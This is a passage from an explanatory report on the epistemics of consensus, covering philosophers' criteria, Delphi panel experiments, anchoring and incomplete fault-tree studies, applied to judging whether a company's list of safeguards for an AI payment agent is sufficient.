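Unanimity can also increase without persuasion. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which panels of AI judges assessed 280 items and then reconsidered. When each judge reconsidered without seeing the others' verdicts, the share of unanimous panels rose from 43.2% to 83.6%. That was about four fifths of the rise when judges saw each other's verdicts and reasoning. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that good arguments persuaded participants when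 a workshop's second session is more unanimous than its first.

### What philosophers ask of a consensus

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a version of the likelihood test for experts. Under his test, a second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disciples who believe whatever their guru believes would agree with the guru in either case, so their agreement adds no support, however many of them there are. Goldman concluded that experts must reach their views at least partly independently for their agreement to add support.

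Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that this undervalues collaboration. Scientists who divide up a problem and rely on each other's results aren't independent, but they often get further than people working alone. Discussion can also correct mistakes. Both sides have a point, because discussion can make each person more accurate but their average less accurate. If it halves the error variance of each of twelve people but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.8, the error variance of their average rises by about half.

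Miller proposes that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. The other possible explanations are luck, circumstances that mislead everyone, and motives unrelated to the truth. Three conditions help rule these out, and each is a matter of degree.

One condition is that the parties mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's counterexample is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, whose agreed document left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings. Workshops that agree on a theme called "undo" can likewise mean different things by it.

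Miller also asks for several kinds of evidence that all appear to support the conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Three workshops all supply the same kind of evidence. Incident records and a trial with planted forgeries would add two more.

The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines that epidemiologists and chemists all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded every study. The variety of evidence would then no longer be reassuring, because one interest could have shaped all of it. Agreement among developers from a single company has a similar weakness, even if they work on different products.

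Diversity may not be enough, however. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that people with quite different biases can agree by accident. Miller illustrates this with stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on excess acid for about thirty years, although bacteria cause many of them. Three largely unrelated influences favoured the acid theory. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

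Staff at the invented company could similarly favour approvals for reasons that don't depend on whether an approver would spot a forgery. Accounts staff might like approvals because they already sign off invoices, IT administrators because an approval makes somebody else responsible for the payment, and managers because auditors ask for them.

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, replies that such coincidences become very unlikely in a large and varied group. Miller answers that this is true only of complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time. Most of what people call consensus is this looser kind of agreement.

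Solomon goes further and doubts that consensus deserves any special status. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many cases of scientific progress without it. Her book *Social Empiricism* considers consensus appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes and its rivals have none. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* objects that arguably no theory has met this standard, including her own best example, plate tectonics. It adds that she overlooks how people have used dissent as a political tool, for instance to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer.

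This objection weakens her standard more than her practical advice. In *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), she argues that pressure to agree can suppress relevant information, and considers combining individual decisions as an alternative to deliberating until everyone agrees. A workshop can do this easily by collecting written answers before anyone speaks.

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) argues that experts who meet to settle a scientific question should consider all the available evidence, weigh it by several relevant standards, and narrow the range of opinion. It is easy to narrow the range badly, for instance by adopting the oldest participant's view.

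In both of Stegenga's examples, the experts weighed varied evidence but failed to agree. Experts at a Canadian meeting in 2006 couldn't settle whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. In the 1950s, American geneticists differed by a factor of more than 1,000 in their estimates of radiation danger, but claimed in their published report that there was "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". They made that claim for public relations, and anyone who read only the report would have mistaken it for evidence.

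Solomon thinks such conferences are rarely useful, because they meet either before the evidence is good enough or after the field has already reached a conclusion. Stakeholder workshops face a different risk. They are held to produce an agreed list and nearly always do, so the existence of a list is weak evidence that the participants' opinions converged.

Stegenga doesn't judge consensus conferences by whether they reach the truth, since anyone who could check that independently wouldn't need the conference. Cooke could check the accuracy of expert panels because they had also answered questions with known answers. Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. In panels that were well calibrated overall, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the most accurate, but in poorly calibrated panels they tended to be the least accurate. This is partly because the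 measure counted two experts as agreeing when their ranges both included or both missed the true value. Still, a reader who knows only that the experts agree can't tell whether the panel is well calibrated. A company could find out by including a few questions whose answers it can check, such as how many planted forgeries its clerks will catch in a trial.

### Why support for each item is not support for the whole list

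If all these conditions hold and three independent, diverse workshops ask for approvals, their agreement is some evidence that approvals are needed. But the workshops would be about equally likely to ask for approvals whether the list was complete or lacked, for example, a limit on which web addresses the agent can reach. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the list is complete is therefore close to 1, however many groups ask for approvals.

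Participants' failure to think of anything to add would be better evidence that a list is complete, provided that they would probably have noticed a gap. The earlier figure of 0.5 for the probability of endorsing an insufficient list was generous, because it assumes that groups that accept complete lists 80% of the time spot a gap in three cases out of eight. If they spot a gap only once in 20 times, they endorse an incomplete list with probability 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Three independent endorsements then raise the probability of sufficiency from 0.50 to 0.54, and ten raise it to 0.63, about as much as a single workshop did under the earlier assumption.

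If one security tester who would spot such a gap half the time finds none, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Whether anyone in the room could have noticed the omission therefore matters more than how many people were there. Miller similarly notes that a common problem in science is that nobody thinks of the alternative, and that a more diverse community considers more alternatives. The chance of noticing a gap is hard to know in advance, but the overlap between what separate teams find gives a rough estimate.

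A claim that requires several items to hold is also less certain than each item alone. If a company is 90% sure that it is protected against each of five independent hazards, it should be 59% sure that it is protected against all five. Any hazards that nobody listed make full protection even less likely.

Votes on separate items can even produce a result that no participant believes. *Deliberation verses outcome* describes a committee that awards a prize to graduating students who meet three criteria: good grades, an outstanding thesis and enough extracurricular activities. If the committee has three members and each thinks that a student fails a different criterion, every criterion passes by two votes to one, although all three members think the student shouldn't get the prize.

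Workshop analysis can do the same to a list of four safeguards. The accounts staff might object that the list lacks a phone call to confirm new bank details, the IT administrators that it lacks a limit on web addresses, and the managers that it lacks a cap on daily payments. If the researchers keep only the items that at least two groups raised, they drop all three objections. Their report would then show three groups agreeing on the four safeguards, even though each group had said that the four weren't enough.

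## Whether Delphi panels become more accurate as they converge

People in a workshop influence one another, so organisers who want separate judgments sometimes use questionnaires instead. The best-known such method is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed for military forecasting in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Delphi panels usually converge within a few rounds. They also tend to become more accurate, but by much less than their convergence would suggest.

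### The procedure and the reasons for it

Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe the classical version:

1. In an optional opening round, panellists answer open questions and suggest issues to consider.
2. The organisers write closed questions about these issues. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons.
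3. The organisers send everyone a summary without names. For numerical questions it might give the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. Panellists compare their own answers with the summary and change them if they wish.
5. The cycle repeats until the answers stop changing, the panel reaches consensus, or the planned number of rounds is over.
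6. The organisers combine the final answers, for example by taking the median.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains what these features are for. Anonymity stops dominant people from deciding the answer, since how much somebody talks has little to do with how much they know. Summaries filter out "noise", the part of a discussion that serves people's own interests rather than the problem. Taking a median means nobody has to give in, because the result reflects every answer even if the panel still disagrees at the end.

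Khodyakov and colleagues say that anonymity also lets people change their minds without losing face. They consider two or three rounds enough for most studies. With more rounds, panellists drop out, and some dissenters may change their answers just to end the process.

The median is also guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers, because every answer on the other side of the median from the truth is further away. If the truth lies within the range of answers, the median is generally closer to it than more than half of them are.

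Researchers often drop one of these features and still call the result a Delphi. In a version common in medicine, 9 to 18 experts rate treatments on a nine-point scale, meet in person to discuss them, and then rate them again. Once they meet, they are no longer anonymous to each other, so experiments on anonymous panels are only partial evidence about this version.

### Students and almanac questions

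In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed estimates, which the researchers could check. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. The basic feedback between rounds was the group's median and quartiles.

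The first answers to the same question often varied by a factor of 10,000. They drew closer with each round, as *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) had already reported, but accuracy improved less. On 220 questions, the second-round median was closer to the truth than the first-round median 89 times, further away 51 times and unchanged 80 times. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and in none of the eleven groups did the median get worse more often than it improved. Still, on a single question, an organiser could expect feedback to improve the median only about 40% of the time and to make it worse about 23% of the time.

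Smaller experiments tried to separate the effect of feedback from that of second thoughts and discussion:

| What happened before the group answered again | Median better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups saw the summary | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| One group saw the summary | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Its comparison group had a day to reconsider, with no summary | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Another group had half an hour to reconsider, with no summary | 4 | 9 | 7 |
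| A group of 23 saw the summary | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same 23 then discussed the questions in small groups | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Reconsidering without a summary didn't help. Dalkey adds that the two groups without a summary improved once they received one, but this is clear for only one of them, in which nine medians improved and five got worse. In the other, six improved and six got worse.

Convergence by itself can't improve a median, which moves only if somebody's estimate crosses it. Suppose five people at the invented company estimate how many of 20 planted forgeries an approver will catch, and answer 4, 6, 8, 12 and 18. If each moves halfway to the median of 8, the answers become 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13. The range has shrunk from 14 to 7, but the median is still 8. If the approver really catches 5, the panel is as wrong as before but looks much surer.

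Dalkey divided his students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers had been more accurate, so when the swingers moved towards the group, the group's average usually moved closer to the truth. This accounted for part of the improvement. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also moved more, so they may have had some relevant knowledge that they hadn't used the first time. But distance from the median had a much stronger effect on how people changed their answers than distance from the truth did.

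The comparison with face-to-face discussion was small. Two groups of five graduate students working at RAND for the summer answered the same 20 questions. Each group answered ten by discussion and ten through four rounds of questionnaires, so every question had one answer of each kind. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussed answer on 7. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four, and Dalkey acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant on its own.

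He gave it more weight because other results supported it. In a study by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate than groups free to work as they liked on 13 of them and less accurate on 2. When the Delphi groups later met to discuss some of the indicators, most of their forecasts got worse, but the groups that had worked freely mostly improved after a similar discussion.

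### Does closer agreement mean a smaller error?

Dalkey found that agreement among first-round answers was only weakly related to their accuracy. For each question, he compared the spread of the answers with the error of their median, using logarithms so that half the true value counted as the same size of error as twice the true value. The correlation between spread and error was 0.26, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error.

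When Dalkey grouped questions with similar spreads and averaged their errors, the pattern was stronger, and average error rose roughly in a straight line with the spread. The two results are compatible because averaging hides how much individual questions vary. An organisation with hundreds of Delphi answers could reasonably place more trust in those with a narrow spread as a group, but agreement on a single question is only weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

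The errors were also about three times as large as random scatter would produce. If people's answers had scattered randomly around the truth, even a large spread would have mostly cancelled out in the median of 14 people. Dalkey calls the excess error "bias", and a median can't remove a bias that most of the group shares.

He suggests that people may also understate their uncertainty when they give a single number. In two experiments, students gave a low, middle and high estimate for each quantity. Combining these ranges produced a spread about three times as wide as that of the single answers, which would be enough to explain the excess error. A panel's answers can therefore look close together partly because nobody asked its members how unsure they were.

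Agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy after feedback. For the same spread of answers, the average error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had probably converged too much. A panel whose first answers were close together therefore gives better evidence than one whose answers became equally close after its members saw the panel's median. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the final round.

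In several experiments, students rated their confidence or competence on each question, usually from 1 to 5. Questions with a high average rating had smaller errors, even among questions with a similar spread of answers, but the students who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group. On questions with an average rating of 3 or more, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were closest together, rising to 1.4 and then 2.6 as the spread widened. Organisers can collect these ratings by adding one question per item.

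### Sackman's critique and later reviews

By the early 1970s, companies and governments had published hundreds of Delphi studies. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 of them and recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown it to be scientifically sound. He acknowledged that he was mainly judging the method, and that he had suggested but not proved that most applications of it were unreliable.

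Sackman objected that the comparisons with discussion put the discussion groups at a disadvantage. Dalkey picked their leaders at random, and Campbell's groups had no leaders and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. Campbell also didn't check whether extending past trends would have forecast the indicators just as well. Sackman cites one experiment with the opposite result, in which Farquhar (1970) gave groups a complex software estimation task and the face-to-face group did substantially better than the Delphi group. That task is closer to choosing safeguards for an agent than estimating the number of telephones is. A workshop with a skilled facilitator also has an advantage that Dalkey's groups lacked.

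Sackman also argued that Delphi produces consensus by suggestion. He compared it to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which appears to move when there is nothing to compare it with. Their estimates of the movement differed when they were alone but soon converged when they heard each other's, and Sherif could shift the estimates by telling people they were underestimating. In Sackman's view, Delphi panellists who see the median have been given the "correct" answer in the same way.

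The comparison explains convergence well but not all of Dalkey's results. If the students had only been conforming, their medians would have been about as likely to get worse as to get better. But suggestion may matter more when panellists know little about the subject, and few people yet know much about how AI agents fail.

Sackman also doubted that panellists think hard. When he served as a panellist, he answered 207 questions about future home communication services in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. Dalkey had found that students made the smallest errors when they had about 30 seconds per question, but he warned against applying this to more complex estimates. Thirty seconds is too short to work out how four safeguards would interact.

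*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments published by then. Some compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", whose separate answers researchers simply combine. Delphi did better in twelve of these studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. If Delphi made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as twelve to two would come up about once in 80 times, but one at least as lopsided as five to one would come up more than once in five. The evidence that Delphi beats combining separate answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats a discussion group.

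A count of Delphi's wins does not measure their size, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, points out that few studies have tested Delphi's accuracy and that these often leave out the relevant conditions. It is therefore hard to say which part of the procedure produces the gains, or when to expect them.

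### Who has to change their mind

According to *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011), a panel improves only if people further from the truth change their answers more than people closer to it, and the changes are on the whole towards the truth. Bolger and Wright call this "virtuous opinion change". Panellists don't know the true answer, so they look for other signs of it, the most visible of which is what the majority thinks.

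Delphi is risky when a minority is right. Suppose nine of ten panellists at a company believe that the bank can recall a payment after two hours, while the tenth used to work at the bank and knows that it can't. A summary that shows only the distribution of answers makes the tenth panellist look like an outlier. Anonymity keeps the others from shouting that person down, but it also hides the work history that should persuade them.

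Bolger and Wright recommend asking panellists for detailed reasons and feeding those back. Dalkey had tried something similar, asking students with extreme answers to explain them. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, but the students were explaining guesses. Dalkey noted that adding more opinions may soon stop helping, and that hard information might work differently, though his team hadn't tested that. A panellist who writes "I used to process recalls, and the limit was 30 minutes" gives information that another panellist can check.

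Research on advice has also found that people usually give too much weight to their own opinion relative to other people's. This can be consistent with Dalkey's finding that his groups converged too much, because people who should change their answers often don't, and those who do have little except the median to guide them.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that measured how often people changed their forecasts separately from how much the changes improved accuracy. Instead of joining a real panel, each participant made a forecast, saw other people's opinions and could then revise the forecast. The researchers varied the size of the supposed group and the diversity of its opinions. People were least likely to change their forecasts when the group was medium-sized, but group size had no effect on how much the changes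 improved accuracy. The number of panellists who revise their answers is therefore a poor measure of how much the panel's accuracy has improved.

In a related 2011 study, Bolger and three other researchers modelled how forecasters of Australian rules football change their opinions. The study's title is a question about whether Delphi increases accuracy or "simply" induces consensus. On the almanac questions, Delphi increased accuracy a little and consensus a lot.

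### Would a second panel give the same answer?

If two panels answer the same questions separately and agree, their result at least doesn't depend on who happened to be invited. Dalkey simulated this by drawing pairs of groups at random from his students' answers and correlating the groups' medians over 20 questions. Larger groups agreed more closely. He also compared real groups that had answered the same questions. They largely agreed on which questions they felt sure about, with correlations between their average confidence ratings ranging from 0.60 to 0.95 and averaging 0.81.

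These results make Delphi look better than it is, because all the students came from much the same place. Dalkey warned that organisers probably never choose small advisory groups at random from everyone qualified. Khodyakov and colleagues report that critics have faulted Delphi for results that are hard to replicate and depend on who sits on the panel.

Two panels can closely replicate each other's estimate and both be wrong. Suppose an approver will miss 12 of 20 planted forgeries, but people in the invented company's industry tend to guess about 5, give or take 3. Two random panels of 15 people would nearly always produce averages within about two of each other, and both would be about seven too low. Larger panels would agree even more closely, but their averages would still be about seven too low. The same problem affects any two groups whose errors are correlated.

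### What counts as consensus

Organisers also decide how much agreement counts as consensus, and they have no standard rule. Khodyakov and colleagues tested five kinds of measure on Delphi data: the median alone, the mean alone, each combined with a measure of spread, and the percentage of panellists who agree. Depending on the measure, the panel had reached consensus on almost every question or on none.

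The same ratings can meet one definition of consensus and fail another. In an invented example, ten panellists rate the need for approvals from 1 to 9 and answer 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Their median is 7.5 and their mean is 6.8, so they reach consensus if the rule is a median of at least 7, but not if it is a mean of at least 7. Eight of the ten rated it 7 or more, which meets a rule of "75% at 7 or above", but only five rated it above 7, which fails a rule of "75% above 7".

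The response scale can also affect how much a panel appears to agree. People are more likely to choose the same answer when they have fewer options, and Khodyakov and colleagues warn that the resulting consensus may come from the scale rather than the panel's views. They therefore recommend choosing the measure before collecting any data. They also advise against offering "I do not know" as an answer, because panellists are experts and can revise a best guess later. This seems unwise for safeguards, because if half the panel doesn't know whether an approver would notice a forgery, that is important for the company to know.

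### What 272 experts said about AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the panel saw charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

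The experts rated 24 risks from an existing catalogue, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own field. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely each was in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming no additional measures against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

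Without additional measures, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues write that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average belief, and the true probability could lie well outside it.

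Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record did. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results broadly match forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose standard, since 2% and 20% would count as matching.

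The study doesn't report consensus on severity because the researchers considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions. They did set a threshold for vulnerability and responsibility, but they describe it inconsistently. In the methods section, consensus requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it. In a supplement, the second figure is more than 50%, and some chart captions mention only the 90% condition. If 20 experts gave eleven ratings of 4, five of 5 and four of 3, they would have consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

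The rule may also partly explain why the panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this difference to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But when the median is the top of the scale, about half or more of the ratings must be exactly on it, which is most of what the second condition requires. A median in the middle of the scale can occur with fewer ratings on it.

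The fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't show that safeguards work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" measures undefined and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also say they didn't ask which measures would work. A company therefore can't use the panel's answers to decide whether to rely on approvals, logs, limited permissions or the ability to undo actions.

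This panel is also not a separate check on the ten Singapore principles. The study's author list, which includes many of the panellists, names Stephen Casper, one of two lead authors on the Singapore document, and three people from Concordia AI, which helped write that document's section on agents.

### From numbers to lists of safeguards

Dalkey chose almanac questions because he could look up the answers. Some questions about safeguards also have answers that can be checked, such as how many planted forgeries an approver will miss or how long it takes to stop an agent. A company can put these questions to a Delphi panel and then check the panel's answers with a trial. But nobody can look up whether a list of safeguards is sufficient, so when a panel converges on a list, nobody can tell whether it has moved towards the right one or away from it.

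A median also requires answers that can be placed on a scale. Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, and these errors partly cancel out, but omissions don't. If nobody on the panel thinks of limiting which web addresses the agent can reach, the summary can't include it, and later rounds only refine opinions about the items already listed. If one person does think of it, a facilitator who keeps only the popular suggestions will remove it before the others have considered it. The guarantee that the median does at least as well as half the panel doesn't cover either case.

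How much the panel knows also matters. Dalkey expected this to be the most important factor in applying his results and the hardest to assess. His students had useful background knowledge about populations and countries, and feedback seems to have helped them use more of it. People who have never watched an agent fail may have little such knowledge to draw on. If so, further rounds would mainly bring their guesses closer together.

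Finally, choosing safeguards involves value judgments, and Dalkey's experiments tested only factual ones. He thought value judgments might still have something like a correct answer, and proposed some signs of it: individual judgments shouldn't be arbitrary, they should converge with feedback, and similar groups should reach similar results. But people who merely conform would also converge, and groups with the same interests would reach similar results even without a correct answer. Dalkey also noted some evidence that people converge very little when saying how they personally feel. If managers who would accept a loss of 50,000 euros a year move towards a panel median of 10,000, they may be compromising or just giving in.

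## How facilitators, examples and discussion steer what a group agrees on

Someone chooses the questions, examples and opening scenario before a group gives its first answer. If those choices influence every group in the same direction, the groups will converge whether or not they are right. Researchers measure this influence by giving different people different materials and comparing their answers. Seeing a number before making an estimate can shift the estimate a great deal, and people who see an incomplete list of causes hardly notice what is missing.

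### The first number

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argue in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people start from whatever value is at hand and usually adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point gap between the anchors. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

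People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. Both were far below the answer, 40,320, probably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't adjust enough.

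An arbitrary number in a question can also sway professionals when they estimate their own work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) tested 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries. They asked about half, chosen at random, whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and asked the others whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated their rate. Developers who had seen the higher number gave estimates about 60 lines per hour higher (95% confidence interval 52 to 69).

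Before the task, 118 of the developers attended a session of two to three hours on biases in judgment, including anchoring. To compare them with the others, the researchers left out three countries with unusually high or low estimates, which left 272 developers. These are their average estimates in lines per hour, without the most extreme fifth at each end:

| Number in the first question | No training | After training |
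|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Difference | 73.3 | 21.2 |

The difference was about 70% smaller after training, but developers who had seen 200 still gave estimates three times as high as those who had seen 1.

Even this may overstate how much the training reduced anchoring. If it had only weakened the influence of the first number, trained developers who saw 1 should have given higher estimates than untrained developers who saw it, but theirs were slightly lower. The session also covered over-optimism and overconfidence, so it may have made developers more modest about their productivity whichever question they got. Developers weren't assigned to training at random, and most of the untrained ones came from an earlier series of experiments. The trained developers gave their estimates straight after the session, and Shepperd and colleagues say the effect may not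 last.

Asking participants whether the facilitator influenced them is a poor way to find out. In an earlier experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, software professionals estimated how long a job would take after hearing what the customer expected, though they knew the customer had no competence in such estimates. The customer's figure affected them strongly, but they said it had affected them little or not at all.

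If the facilitator at the invented company explains approvals with the words "say, for payments above 1,000 euros", all three workshops may settle on limits near 1,000 euros, partly because of that example. If answers moved by 37% of the difference between anchors, as they did among the untrained developers, using 5,000 euros as the example instead would have raised the average limit by about 1,500 euros.

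The answer format can also give people a starting point for their estimates. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tend to spread probability too evenly across the categories a questionnaire offers. In the Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, an expert who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels of harm would have given catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's highest average of 21.5%. The experts may have had better reasons for their figures, but giving some of them a different set of levels would have shown how much the format contributed.

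### The first example

Seeing a number can raise or lower people's estimates, while seeing an example can change which kinds of answer they consider. Designers who see an example tend to produce something very like it, which design researchers call fixation. Common examples cause more fixation than unusual ones.

The wording of a list can have a similar effect. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave 42 postgraduate students the same 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design it on paper. Half the students received a list of "ideas", worded as things the system "might" do, such as measure calorie intake, and the others received a list of "requirements", worded as things it "shall" do. Two judges scored the designs without knowing which list each student had received.

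The designs based on "requirements" were less original and more practical than those based on "ideas". In a random pair with one design from each group, the "ideas" design was more likely to score higher on originality, by 49 percentage points, and the "requirements" design was more likely to score higher on practicality, by 41 points. Both margins are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 13 to 74), and one of the judges was also an author. A second experiment, with 34 students and a list sorted by priority, tested the same two effects and showed the same overall pattern.

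To find out why this happens, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues observed 42 software designers working in pairs (*How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, 2021). The designers tended to accept the requirements and priorities on the list and to reject newer ideas.

A workshop slide that says "the agent shall ask for approval" could therefore lead participants to discuss how approvals should work and forget to ask whether approvals would catch a forged invoice. Losing some originality in exchange for more practical designs is worthwhile when the company is designing the approval screen, but originality matters more while it is still looking for hazards.

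### What people don't notice is missing

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on incomplete lists, which they also describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The researchers told the students that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

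Some students saw a version with three of the named branches removed. If they had allowed for the gap, they would have assigned those failures to "other". Students who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together, so students who didn't see those three branches should have given "other" about 47%. They gave it 14%. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience:

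| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" in fact | Share of the gap they allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The second group of students didn't see the battery branch, although students with the full diagram had blamed the battery more than anything else.

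Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. In the last column, the mechanics allowed for 41% of the gap and students with the same diagram for only 16%, but there were few mechanics. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't allow for everything missing. Expertise therefore seems to help, though not enough to assume a list is complete because an expert points out nothing missing.

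Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people miss the gap. People may not think of causes that aren't shown (availability), may count them under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). They conclude that availability is a broad threat to such judgments. It is also the hardest of the three for a facilitator to fix, because clearer labels or a warning that the list is incomplete won't bring a forgotten hazard to mind.

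A prepared list of risks or menu of safeguards could work like the shortened diagram. In the earlier example, the invented company's limit was 10,000 euros a year, its known hazards cost 5,000 and an unlisted one cost 12,000. If participants saw a chart of the known hazards with an "other" box, they might allow for only as large a share of the unlisted losses as people in the experiment did. They would then estimate total losses of about 6,900 euros at the students' rate of 16%, or about 9,900 at the mechanics' rate of 41%. Both estimates are under the limit, so the workshops could agree that the safeguards are sufficient when the real total is 17,000.

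The second study by Slovic and colleagues gives more reason to expect this mistake. People who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall, so an incomplete list can make the whole system seem safer.

People rarely fill in an "other" box even when a list has large gaps, so the small number of write-in answers in the permissions survey by Salerno and colleagues is also weak evidence that its options were complete.

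Opening a workshop with an example, such as a forged invoice, may also make that hazard seem more likely than it is. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can imagine or recall it, and Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier.

The news can have the same effect on groups that never meet. When Combs and Slovic compared newspapers in Oregon and Massachusetts, the numbers of articles about 41 causes of death correlated at 0.98. Relative to the number of deaths, both papers reported homicides and accidents far more often than disease. People's estimates of how many died from each cause followed the coverage closely, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers. Slovic and colleagues note that papers could instead be printing what readers already worry about. If coverage does shape people's judgments, workshops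 in different cities could all rank the same widely reported agent failure first.

### False summaries and polite answers

A Delphi organiser can also steer a panel through the summary given between rounds. Cyphert and Gant (1971) tested this in a study of the goals of a school of education. They included a bogus goal, which participants first rated below average, and then falsely reported that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, also gave panellists false feedback and found that their ratings moved towards it.

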